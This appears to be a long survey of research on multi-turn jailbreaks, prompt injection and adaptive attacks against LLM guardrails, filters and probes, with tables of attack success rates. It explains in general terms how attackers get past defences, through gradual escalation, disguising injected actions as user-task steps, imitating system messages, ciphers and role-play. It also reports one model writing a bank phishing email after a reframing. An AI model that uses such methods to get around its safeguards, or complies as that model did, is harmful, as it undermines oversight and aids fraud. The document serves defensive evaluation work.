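| 5 | A small addition | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

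The filter that reads only the latest message never blocks anything. In the fifth message, the attacker asks for an addition to a text that this filter doesn't receive, so it must give the message the same score whether the text is a genuine notice or a phishing email. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would block the attack, but also an employee making the same request about a real notice. A filter that reads only the answer lets the attack through too, because a good phishing email looks like something the bank would send. Only the filters that read the conversation give the attack a score that reaches the threshold.

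It takes less compute to keep scoring messages separately and then combine the scores. Averaging them doesn't work, because an average can't exceed the highest single score (0.18 here). A running total can get too high even when every message is harmless, since 20 messages that score 0.05 each add up to 1.00.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposed a compromise for filters that look for suspicious phrases. In essence, the conversation's score is

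$$\min\left(1,\ \max_i s_i+0.45\,\frac{m}{n}+b\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of message $i$, $m$ of the $n$ messages contain a suspicious phrase, and $b$ is a bonus for signs such as steadily rising scores or near-identical messages. Four messages that each score 0.50 have an average of 0.50, but this formula gives them at least 0.95.

The formula flagged 534 of 588 attacks and 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations. However, Corll built nearly all of the attacks from phrases in a collection of known jailbreaks. The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocent language, and Corll left these out of the main results as beyond what phrase matching can do. Combining the scores can't help when none of the messages looks suspicious.

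### Reading the whole conversation

Giving a filter more text doesn't always help. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe computes how training the model to agree to a prompt would change its parameters, then compares the direction of that change with the direction for known harmful prompts.

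The researchers applied the detector to the user's messages one at a time, three at a time, and all at once, keeping the highest score in the first two cases. They tested it on 537 attacks written by people and 149 successful attacks by an automated version of Crescendo. The harmless set was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. The figures below give the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

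| Text scored | Llama 3.1 8B, human attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, Crescendo | Qwen 2.5 7B, human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message at a time | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three messages at a time | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All messages at once | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector spotted the human attacks best when it read one message at a time. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages dilute the signal from the few suspicious ones. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen, where reading everything at once worked slightly better, although no setting was much better than chance.

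The Crescendo result is more worrying because successful attacks often looked safer to the detector than ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages were formal and polite, and the harmful content usually appeared in the model's answers, which the detector never read. Llama Guard 3, also limited to the user's messages, did even worse. When it scored the messages one at a time, it rated a harmless conversation as more suspicious than a successful Crescendo attack about 86% of the time. Meta designed Llama Guard to read the model's answers too, so this result doesn't show how well it works in normal use.

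The detector's false positive rate also depended heavily on which harmless conversations were used to test it. At the same threshold, it flagged 9% of tidy, machine-written conversations and 91% of real ones. A developer who tested only on the machine-written set would have thought the detector was nearly ready for use.

Filters do much better when they learn how messages relate to each other. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter from the security company Zscaler. One network turns each message into an embedding, and a second detects patterns across the conversation, such as a return to a topic the model had refused to discuss. The filter caught 92.1% of the attacks in a test set of 14,038 conversations and flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. When the researchers replaced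 the second network with a simple average of the embeddings, the filter caught only 75.6% of the attacks and flagged 4.6% of the harmless conversations. Both versions used the same embedding model, so most of the gain probably came from how the filter combined the messages.

This design also saves computation. A standard language model compares every word piece with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. For 24 messages of 256 word pieces each, the model makes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer if it reads them as one text, and about 1.6 million if it reads them separately. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that saves computation in another way, by updating a running summary after each message. On a test of 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, it had an F1 score of 84 on the 0-to-100 scale used earlier,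 compared with 67 for two filters that don't keep track of the conversation.

Such scores don't show how a filter would perform in daily use, where attacks are much rarer. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are attacks. Hu and colleagues' filter would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 2,800 harmless conversations, roughly 30 false alarms per attack caught. The bank could use it to choose conversations for a closer check, but probably not to block customers automatically. Tracking a conversation also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch an attack. The monitor in Pratap and colleagues' audit raised no alarm in 88% of successful attacks.

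### Reading the answer in context

In the bank example, the finished email and the conversation that produced it together give the clearest evidence of harm. Anthropic's newer filters read both. Cunningham and colleagues compared such a filter with the older pair of separate input and output filters. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one, so the rate fell by about half.

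This evidence is weaker than it seems from the number of queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 weaknesses were spread randomly across the queries, the newer system would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. A later version that also reads both sides had 5 weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the newer system, which makes a real improvement more likely. But the older filters guarded a different model, and the testers could use any kind of jailbreak, so the comparison doesn't isolate attacks spread over several turns.

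The first version of the new filter also took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, because it used a larger model to read answers. A filter that waits for the answer also acts later. This matters little if it can cut off a chatbot's reply partway through, but an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

### Skilled people against single-turn defences

Developers and researchers have mostly tested model-level defences with single messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how well those results carry over to conversations with skilled attackers, using four defences built on Llama 3 8B and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Experienced red-teamers had up to 30 minutes per attempt and no limit on messages. If one only partly succeeded, or a reviewer rejected the result, another started afresh,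 up to a maximum of three people per request.

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-message attacks on the three defences that anyone can download. The fourth, CYGNET, is proprietary, so its automated result comes from its developers' own tests. The "any of six" column counts a request as a success if at least one automated attack worked.

| Defence | What it does | ASR, best automated attack | ASR, any of six | ASR, people |
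|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harm | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Trains the model against disturbances to its activations | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | Uses a method related to RR | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

People succeeded on more than 70% of the requests against three of the four defences. Against the three open defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often than they broke RR, although the different test conditions make that comparison uncertain.

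The experiment doesn't show that the extra turns caused the gap, because the people had several other advantages:

- **Skill.** Most of them had already tested at least three leading language models before release, and they could invent a new approach when an old one failed.
- **Time.** A successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The automated attacks had limits on computing or steps instead, so the two efforts are hard to compare.
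- **Tries.** A person could send many messages within one attempt, and some requests went to a second or third person.
- **Settings.** They could choose between three levels of randomness in the model's answers.

Two of the six automated attacks also had an advantage because they used the model's parameters, which the human attackers never saw. The judging was slightly stricter for the human attackers, so it probably didn't inflate their results.

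Li and colleagues found that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. But they never limited attackers to a single turn, and an attacker who fails with one message and succeeds with the next has used two turns without necessarily building up to the request gradually. The published collection of 537 successful conversations, which Sheta and colleagues also used, gives a rough idea of how often this might have happened. Its labels list the main tactic as a series of harmless-looking steps in 109 conversations (20%), simply asking for the harmful content in 146, and hiding the content among symbols, synonyms or other text in 156. The last two tactics can work in a single message, though the attackers may have combined them with others.

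The study by Li and colleagues is evidence that defences that work well against single messages may not hold up against skilled people in conversation. It doesn't show how a fix for a specific jailbreak would fare when an attacker spreads that jailbreak over several turns, because the researchers deliberately left out defences that developers had trained against one particular attack.

### More turns or more tries

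Perhaps a conversation mainly gives the attacker more tries. Yang and colleagues argued this in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), where they found that automated multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to repeating single-turn ones. As Corll summarises their result, success after $k$ attempts follows a curve of the form

$$S(k)=A-B\,e^{-ck}$$

If every request has the same chance $p$ of success on each try, the earlier formula for independent tries, $1-(1-p)^k$, is this curve with $A=B=1$ and $c=-\ln(1-p)$. An $A$ below 1 would mean that some requests keep failing however often the attacker tries.

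If each turn is just another attempt, a fix that lowers the chance of success per message should also help in conversations, as should limiting the number of attempts. If earlier turns make the model more likely to answer, the developer needs to train and test the model on whole conversations.

Published comparisons often can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of having more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference partly to the erosion of the model's defences. But if an attacker made five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. Real retries would probably do somewhat worse, because some requests are much harder than others, so the conversation may have helped, but the result doesn't show that it did.

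Other comparisons change more than the number of turns. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that three models gave more harmful responses when a simulated user pursued a goal over several turns than when the user stated the whole goal in one query. The single query did not disguise the goal, so disguise could explain part of the difference. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with disguised single prompts and still found that conversations succeeded more often when each had one attempt. But one conversation attempt can include six messages, and a different program wrote the single prompts.

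Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, showed how much such choices can matter. They rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks and ran them on 159 requests from HarmBench. They first used each attack's original settings and judge, with up to 50 messages to the model. They then allowed at most ten messages and no restarts, and counted a success only if three judges agreed.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, controlled | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, controlled |
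|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Crescendo went from fourth place to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5. The attacks' scores fell for different reasons. On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door lost 69.2 points when all three judges had to agree, but only 7.5 when it had fewer messages. ActorBreaker lost 21.4 points from the stricter judging and 34.0 from having fewer messages.

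Under the stricter conditions, the best multi-turn attack still succeeded on about two thirds of the requests to GPT-4o and a quarter of those to GPT-5. But the controlled comparison includes only multi-turn attacks, so it can't show how much worse a single-turn attack would have done with the same ten messages.

In the two strongest attacks in the study, Crescendo and XTeaming, each message is based on the model's previous answers, which isn't possible when someone just resends a fixed prompt. But repeating one strategy with random variation eventually worked about as well as trying a series of different strategies, as one would expect if the number of tries matters most.

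Even if Yang and colleagues are right that turns make no difference to how models respond, a filter that reads one message at a time could still be a poor defence. A plain request to the bank's assistant for a phishing email will probably trigger the input filter every time it is sent, but the same request spread over five harmless messages may never trigger it.

### Newer models

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) was a small test of three leading models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). An attacking model pursued five harmful goals against each, for up to ten rounds per conversation, and three judges scored every answer. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. In the other, GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email impersonating a bank, then wrote one when the attacker presented the request as a security exercise.

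In the other 11 conversations, the models mostly settled into refusing, with no sign that their resistance gradually weakened. The results don't look like the effect of simply retrying either. If every round had the same 20% chance of success as the first, about ten of the remaining 12 conversations would have ended in a jailbreak by round ten, but only one did. Some goals may have been much harder than others. The models could also see their earlier refusals, which may have made them more careful than in a fresh conversation.

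The test is too small to support firm conclusions. It included one conversation for each pairing of goal and model, and the 95% range for the overall success rate runs from about 8% to 55%. The attacker was also poorly prepared for long conversations, because Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-turn examples. In earlier trials with up to 30 rounds, it gradually stopped pursuing its goal and began to thank the other model for its insights. In the main test, it refused three times to write an attack, all in conversations with Gemini. A better attacker might have succeeded more often in the later rounds.

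Developers' own tests suggest that a model's performance on single messages and on conversations can change independently. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable answers to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, but gave longer and more detailed answers than is desirable in some sensitive areas. Safety instructions in the system prompt helped in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. OpenAI says that new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

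### From one multi-turn attack to another

There is much less evidence on whether training against some multi-turn attacks protects against others. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with their training data, but most of the strategies in the test, such as gradual escalation and personas, also appear in the training set. Albrethsen and colleagues also tested on new conversations, but some came from the same collections as the training data. Both results therefore mostly show how the filters handle new examples of familiar strategies.

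The same limit applies to training the model itself. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on about 900 safe conversations and describes them as robust against the patterns in three published attack methods, including Crescendo. But it built the training data around those three methods, so the robustness may not extend to other methods.

Sheta and colleagues' test comes closer, because they trained their detector on single harmful prompts, without either kind of multi-turn attack. The detector generalised fairly well to the conversations written by people but not at all to successful Crescendo attacks. If they had tested it only on the human-written conversations, it would have seemed to generalise to multi-turn attacks as a whole. A filter trained on conversations might do better, but a developer would need to test it on an attack strategy left out of its training.

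## Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. They notice what the bank's assistant blocked, guess why, and write the next attempt accordingly. Someone who gives up after a list of published jailbreaks fails is not adaptive, and neither is a program that runs the same search against every system. In CAISI's test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an attack written for that model succeeded far more often than the best existing attack.

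### How an attack adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the most promising to produce the next batch. Human attackers do this by trial and error. Some programs use the model's parameters to calculate which small changes to a text would make a forbidden answer more likely. Others train an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, or keep a pool of attacks and have a language model rewrite the best ones.

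The loop depends heavily on the score. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker gets ten yes-or-no choices right, which allows 1,024 combinations. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded will need about 512 attempts on average, but one who also learns how many choices were right can change one at a time and will need at most 11. Real systems give less exact feedback, but an attacker can often tell a flat refusal from a hesitant one. Nasr and colleagues' search program used a second language model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would have reduced the search to random guessing.

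Researchers learned to test defences with attacks adapted to them while working on image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and many researchers proposed defences against such changes. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting the altered pictures. Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 broke more published defences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. Automated attacks on image classifiers needed little computation and worked far better than people could. Automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better. Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model defences still get weaker tests than image-classifier defences got a decade ago, because developers reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run general attack programs without adjusting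 them to the defence.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Several of the defences are meant to stop prompt injections. The researchers tested these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while injected instructions try to divert it. They compared AgentDojo's own fixed attack with their search program, which could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

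| Defence | What it does | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
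| Protect AI | Filters text | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | Filters text (a Google product) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and flags repeated actions | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, while the adaptive search always succeeded. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested only the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini could have reported an attack success rate of zero for any defence, even one that had no effect.

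PIGuard held up best, at 71%, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if it were tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. Spotlighting had almost no effect on three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini it lowered the adaptive attack success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the agent's usefulness. The researchers believe that a larger attack budget would overcome this protection too, though they did not test it. The program ran only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run, so moderate differences between defences are uncertain.

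The remaining defences did no better:

- Meta SecAlign is a model that its developers trained to resist injected instructions. It had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% under adaptive search.
- Circuit Breakers is the method that Li and colleagues tested under the name RR. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests.
- StruQ, which also trains the model against injections, failed in every case tested.
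- RPO is a system prompt that its developers optimised against collected attacks. The success rate against it was 98%.
- DataSentinel hides a secret word in its test for injections. The attacker got past it every time.

At least seven of the twelve defences resemble fixes, because their developers trained or tuned them on collected attacks. The attacks that broke the AgentDojo defences seem to have been of known kinds, since Nasr and colleagues saw no strategy in the search program's output that had not already appeared in research or online. Many successful injections presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's own task, or imitated a system message. The defences therefore failed against variants and combinations of known attack classes, the attacks to which a fix should generalise best.

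The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attacking program may raise its score without breaking the defence. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model scored well just by repeating a phrase many times.

Nasr and colleagues left out one kind of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't add an action to the plan, so the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Such defences are an exception, and they work because they don't have to recognise attacks. However, they suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, and they make the agent noticeably less useful.

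### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned at once whether they had succeeded. They beat every challenge, though they did not know which defences, if any, were in use.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. Up to a few hundred people worked on each scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the program had a single run, so this doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The collective result may still be more relevant to a company whose product is open to the public,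 because the company also faces many attackers, and its guardrails may fail if just one of them publishes a method.

### Whether real attackers have these advantages

The automated attackers had help that many real attackers lack. The search program received the filters' confidence scores, and the attacking model trained by reinforcement learning received the part of each paper that explained the defence. Nasr and colleagues also placed no artificial limit on computing power.

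Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. A defence may legitimately depend on a calculation beyond current technology, but Nasr and colleagues would not accept one that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day.

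This is a fair standard for claiming that a defence is robust, though it doesn't measure how many of the bank's actual attackers a defence would stop. The results suggest that the extra help was often unnecessary. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. On a Llama model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full information. Participants in the competition got through without seeing any filter scores.

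A more serious difference is whether the attacker gets feedback from the agent itself. A stranger who hides an instruction in an email usually can't see how the recipient's assistant responds to it. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can test the attack on their own account first. The company could look for accounts that keep triggering its filters, a defence the experiment did not include.

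### Fixed attacks and attacks made during training

If a defence trained on old attacks fails against new ones, the developer could make new attacks throughout the training. Let $\theta$ be the guardrail's parameters and $L$ a loss that is high when the guardrail fails. Training on a fixed set of attacks $A$ looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}L(\theta,a)$$

Training with attacks made in the loop looks for

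$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training example and $\delta$ is a change to it from an allowed set $S$. After each parameter update, the training program searches again for the $\delta$ that does the most damage. The guardrail can't succeed by learning the quirks of particular attacks, because the search keeps replacing those attacks.

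According to Nasr and colleagues, only the second method has given meaningful robustness in image recognition, and only against the kinds of change that $S$ contains. For example, if $S$ contains every change that alters each pixel by no more than a small amount, a classifier trained this way may still fail when someone rotates the picture.

Both parts of the method are harder with language. No simple measure covers every text that makes the same harmful request, so the developer can't easily define $S$. The search also takes a lot of computation. The original version of GCG, the program that looks for optimised strings, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one short string. A developer could hardly repeat that for every example after every change to the parameters.

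Of the twelve defences, DataSentinel comes closest to testing this method on language models. Its detector is a language model that has to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If it fails, the text has presumably overridden its instructions. The developers trained the detector with a min-max objective like the one above, and reported almost no misses against GCG and some adaptive attacks of their own. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model nevertheless redirected the protected system to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. It redefined the task so that nothing appeared to override it.

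The attacking model scored low against DataSentinel at first. Partway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked, and its scores then rose quickly. A tester who had stopped early would have concluded that the defence was robust.

Earlier examples also suggest that training protects mainly against attacks similar to those it used. LAT resisted automated attacks much better than attacks by people, and R2D2, trained against optimised strings, complied with harmful requests phrased in the past tense. DARWIN's attacks keep changing while its filter trains, but its test results come from fixed benchmarks. Generating new attacks during training may well help language models more than using a fixed list, but none of these results shows that it protects them from an attacker who uses a different kind of attack.

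### Filters built from a description of forbidden content

The best evidence for a more optimistic view comes from filters that learn what content is forbidden, instead of only what attacks look like. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of the Anthropic filters discussed earlier. Training starts with a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of every kind on the list.

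Sharma and colleagues translate and reword the examples, put some into the style of known jailbreaks, and add attacks written by an automated red-teamer, so the results don't show what a description could achieve alone. The description still determines what the filters must recognise, whatever the language, wording or style. The output filter is a further obstacle because, after each word piece, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.

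Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They could adapt their attacks because they knew how the system was built and could revise a submission after learning which answers had passed. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but nine got answers that detailed to more than six questions. The most successful reports mostly worked by rewording questions until they seemed innocent, or by producing very long answers that happened to match the grading criteria.

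The tested version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model. They tested it on a set of attacks that included 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% without the filters to under 5% with them. This is one of the stronger results on new attacks, but the test was probably not completely held out, because the researchers set the blocking thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible in a collection that included those 5,681 attempts.

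In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with filters against chemical weapons content. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, all of which were already known.

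Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and updated the filters.

Willison criticised the original bounty for counting only universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need reliable answers about many steps. As a rough model, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a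 process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But an attacker may find some of the missing steps in other sources, so partial jailbreaks matter more than this figure suggests.

Anthropic's later filters were harder to beat, though the evidence on universal jailbreaks is limited. Cunningham and colleagues report that, of the 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair of filters, four drew answers to every question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The first filter that read requests and answers together had one such weakness, which took 100 hours to find. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the next version, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

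Testers again found no universal jailbreak in the version now meant for live use, after about 198,000 attempts. If that version were as vulnerable as the oldest one, which yielded four in 695,000 queries, testers would still find none in this many attempts about a third of the time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that determined experts would succeed again.

### Generalising across several kinds of change

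A defence may cope with one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this for detectors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations of the protected model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes need very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

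The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other short prompts and conversations, very long texts containing a harmful request, known jailbreaks, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The figures below are the share of harmful inputs each detector missed. Each of the four detectors flagged about 1% or less of ordinary short prompts.

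| Detector | Short requests | Long texts | Conversations | Known jailbreaks | Story rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Probe, weighted average | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Probe, highest short window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

Averages work badly on long texts because the harmless parts dilute the harmful one. A request of 100 word pieces makes up about 0.01% of a text of 900,000. The third probe therefore computes a weighted average over every run of ten word pieces and keeps the highest:

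$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the evidence of harm at word piece $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the probe gives it. This change cut the share of attacks missed in long texts from 88% to 3%. The probe was not trained on long texts. Including them would have made training 22 times as expensive.

The same change barely helped with the story rewrites. The weighted average already caught 98% of the known jailbreaks but missed 88% of the attacks in long texts, so a developer who tested only on the known jailbreaks would have wrongly thought it generalised well. Training on conversations didn't solve the problem with long texts either, since even the third probe missed a quarter of those attacks.

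The story rewrites were not fully adaptive attacks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, without feedback from the probe. The researchers also tried a version with feedback, but it was not significantly better. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, though their work helped Google deploy probes in Gemini. They recommend passing cases the probe is uncertain about to a language model. Doing so for about 8% of cases gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

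### An argument that no guardrail is complete

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, goes further and argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every forbidden prompt. Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every guardrail is a computation. Vassilev treats it as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the program can verify.
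2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If one of them were the longest, someone could add a harmless sentence to it and get a longer one.
3. Choose a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
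4. No checker can verify this statement for any prompt when $n$ is large. If one could, a simple program could go through all prompts and proofs and output the first prompt with a valid proof. That program would need only about $c+\log_2 n$ bits, where $c$ is a constant, because $n$ is the only part of it that changes. It would be shorter than $n$ bits and yet output a prompt that no such short program can output, which is a contradiction.
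5. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The first four steps are modelled on a well-known proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. The unverifiable statement is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could print it. Vassilev even defines the forbidden prompts as those the policy blocks. A filter that refused everything would let no forbidden prompt through, so a valid proof would have to take harmless requests into account, and this one doesn't.

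The conclusion may still be true of every useful guardrail. Vassilev also argues, less formally, that guardrails have a finite number of rules, while there are endless ways to hide or blur an intention in language. Together, this argument and the record of broken defences are a better reason to accept the conclusion than the theorem is.

Even a valid proof that successful attacks exist would not show how hard they are to find. For example, somebody could in principle guess any password of 20 random letters, but there are about $2\times10^{28}$ possibilities. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding an attack, and sees this as room for defenders to improve their systems. In a summary by NIST, he recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources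 than attackers have.

### What a higher cost is worth

JBShield reads a model's activations and flags a prompt only if it finds signals of both harmful content and jailbreaking. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) evaded the detector by adjusting the GCG attack so that it also kept the signal of harmful content low. The adjusted attack succeeded 46% of the time on average on Llama 3 8B, and recalibrating the detector did not solve the problem.

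They then built a detector that tracks the model's tendency to refuse across several layers and positions. An attacker can't easily suppress the refusal and still make these readings look like those of a harmless prompt. Their best attack on the new detector, made with full knowledge of it, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. If the attacker doesn't care which request succeeds, the computation needed per success rose from $1/0.46$ to $13/0.07$ units, or about 85-fold. This figure is rough because the researchers were testing their own defence and concentrated on optimised strings. Another kind of attack might get through with less computation.

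Many defences add much less work for attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even PIGuard only raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, although this leaves out the scenarios in which the search failed. A few dozen extra queries would hardly hinder anyone. MELON had a larger effect in the competition, where it lowered the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%, or one in 250. That would discourage a casual attacker but not someone with a program that can submit thousands.

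Whether a higher cost deters an attacker depends on what the attack is worth. Suppose it costs $C$ to find a working attack, the attacker can use it $m$ times before the developer fixes it, and each use is worth $v$. The attack pays if

$$mv>C$$

A defence that raises $C$ tenfold deters only the attackers who stood to gain between $C$ and $10C$. Someone who wants a phishing email from the bank's assistant may be deterred, because they could write it themselves or use a less guarded model, but someone who wants help with a weapon may stand to gain more than $10C$. Once an attacker publishes a working method, $C$ falls almost to zero for everyone else.

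The developer can also reduce the other side of the inequality. A bank lowers $v$ by not letting its assistant send emails or move money. Quick fixes like those RapidResponseBench measures lower $m$, even if an adaptive attacker will eventually get around each one.

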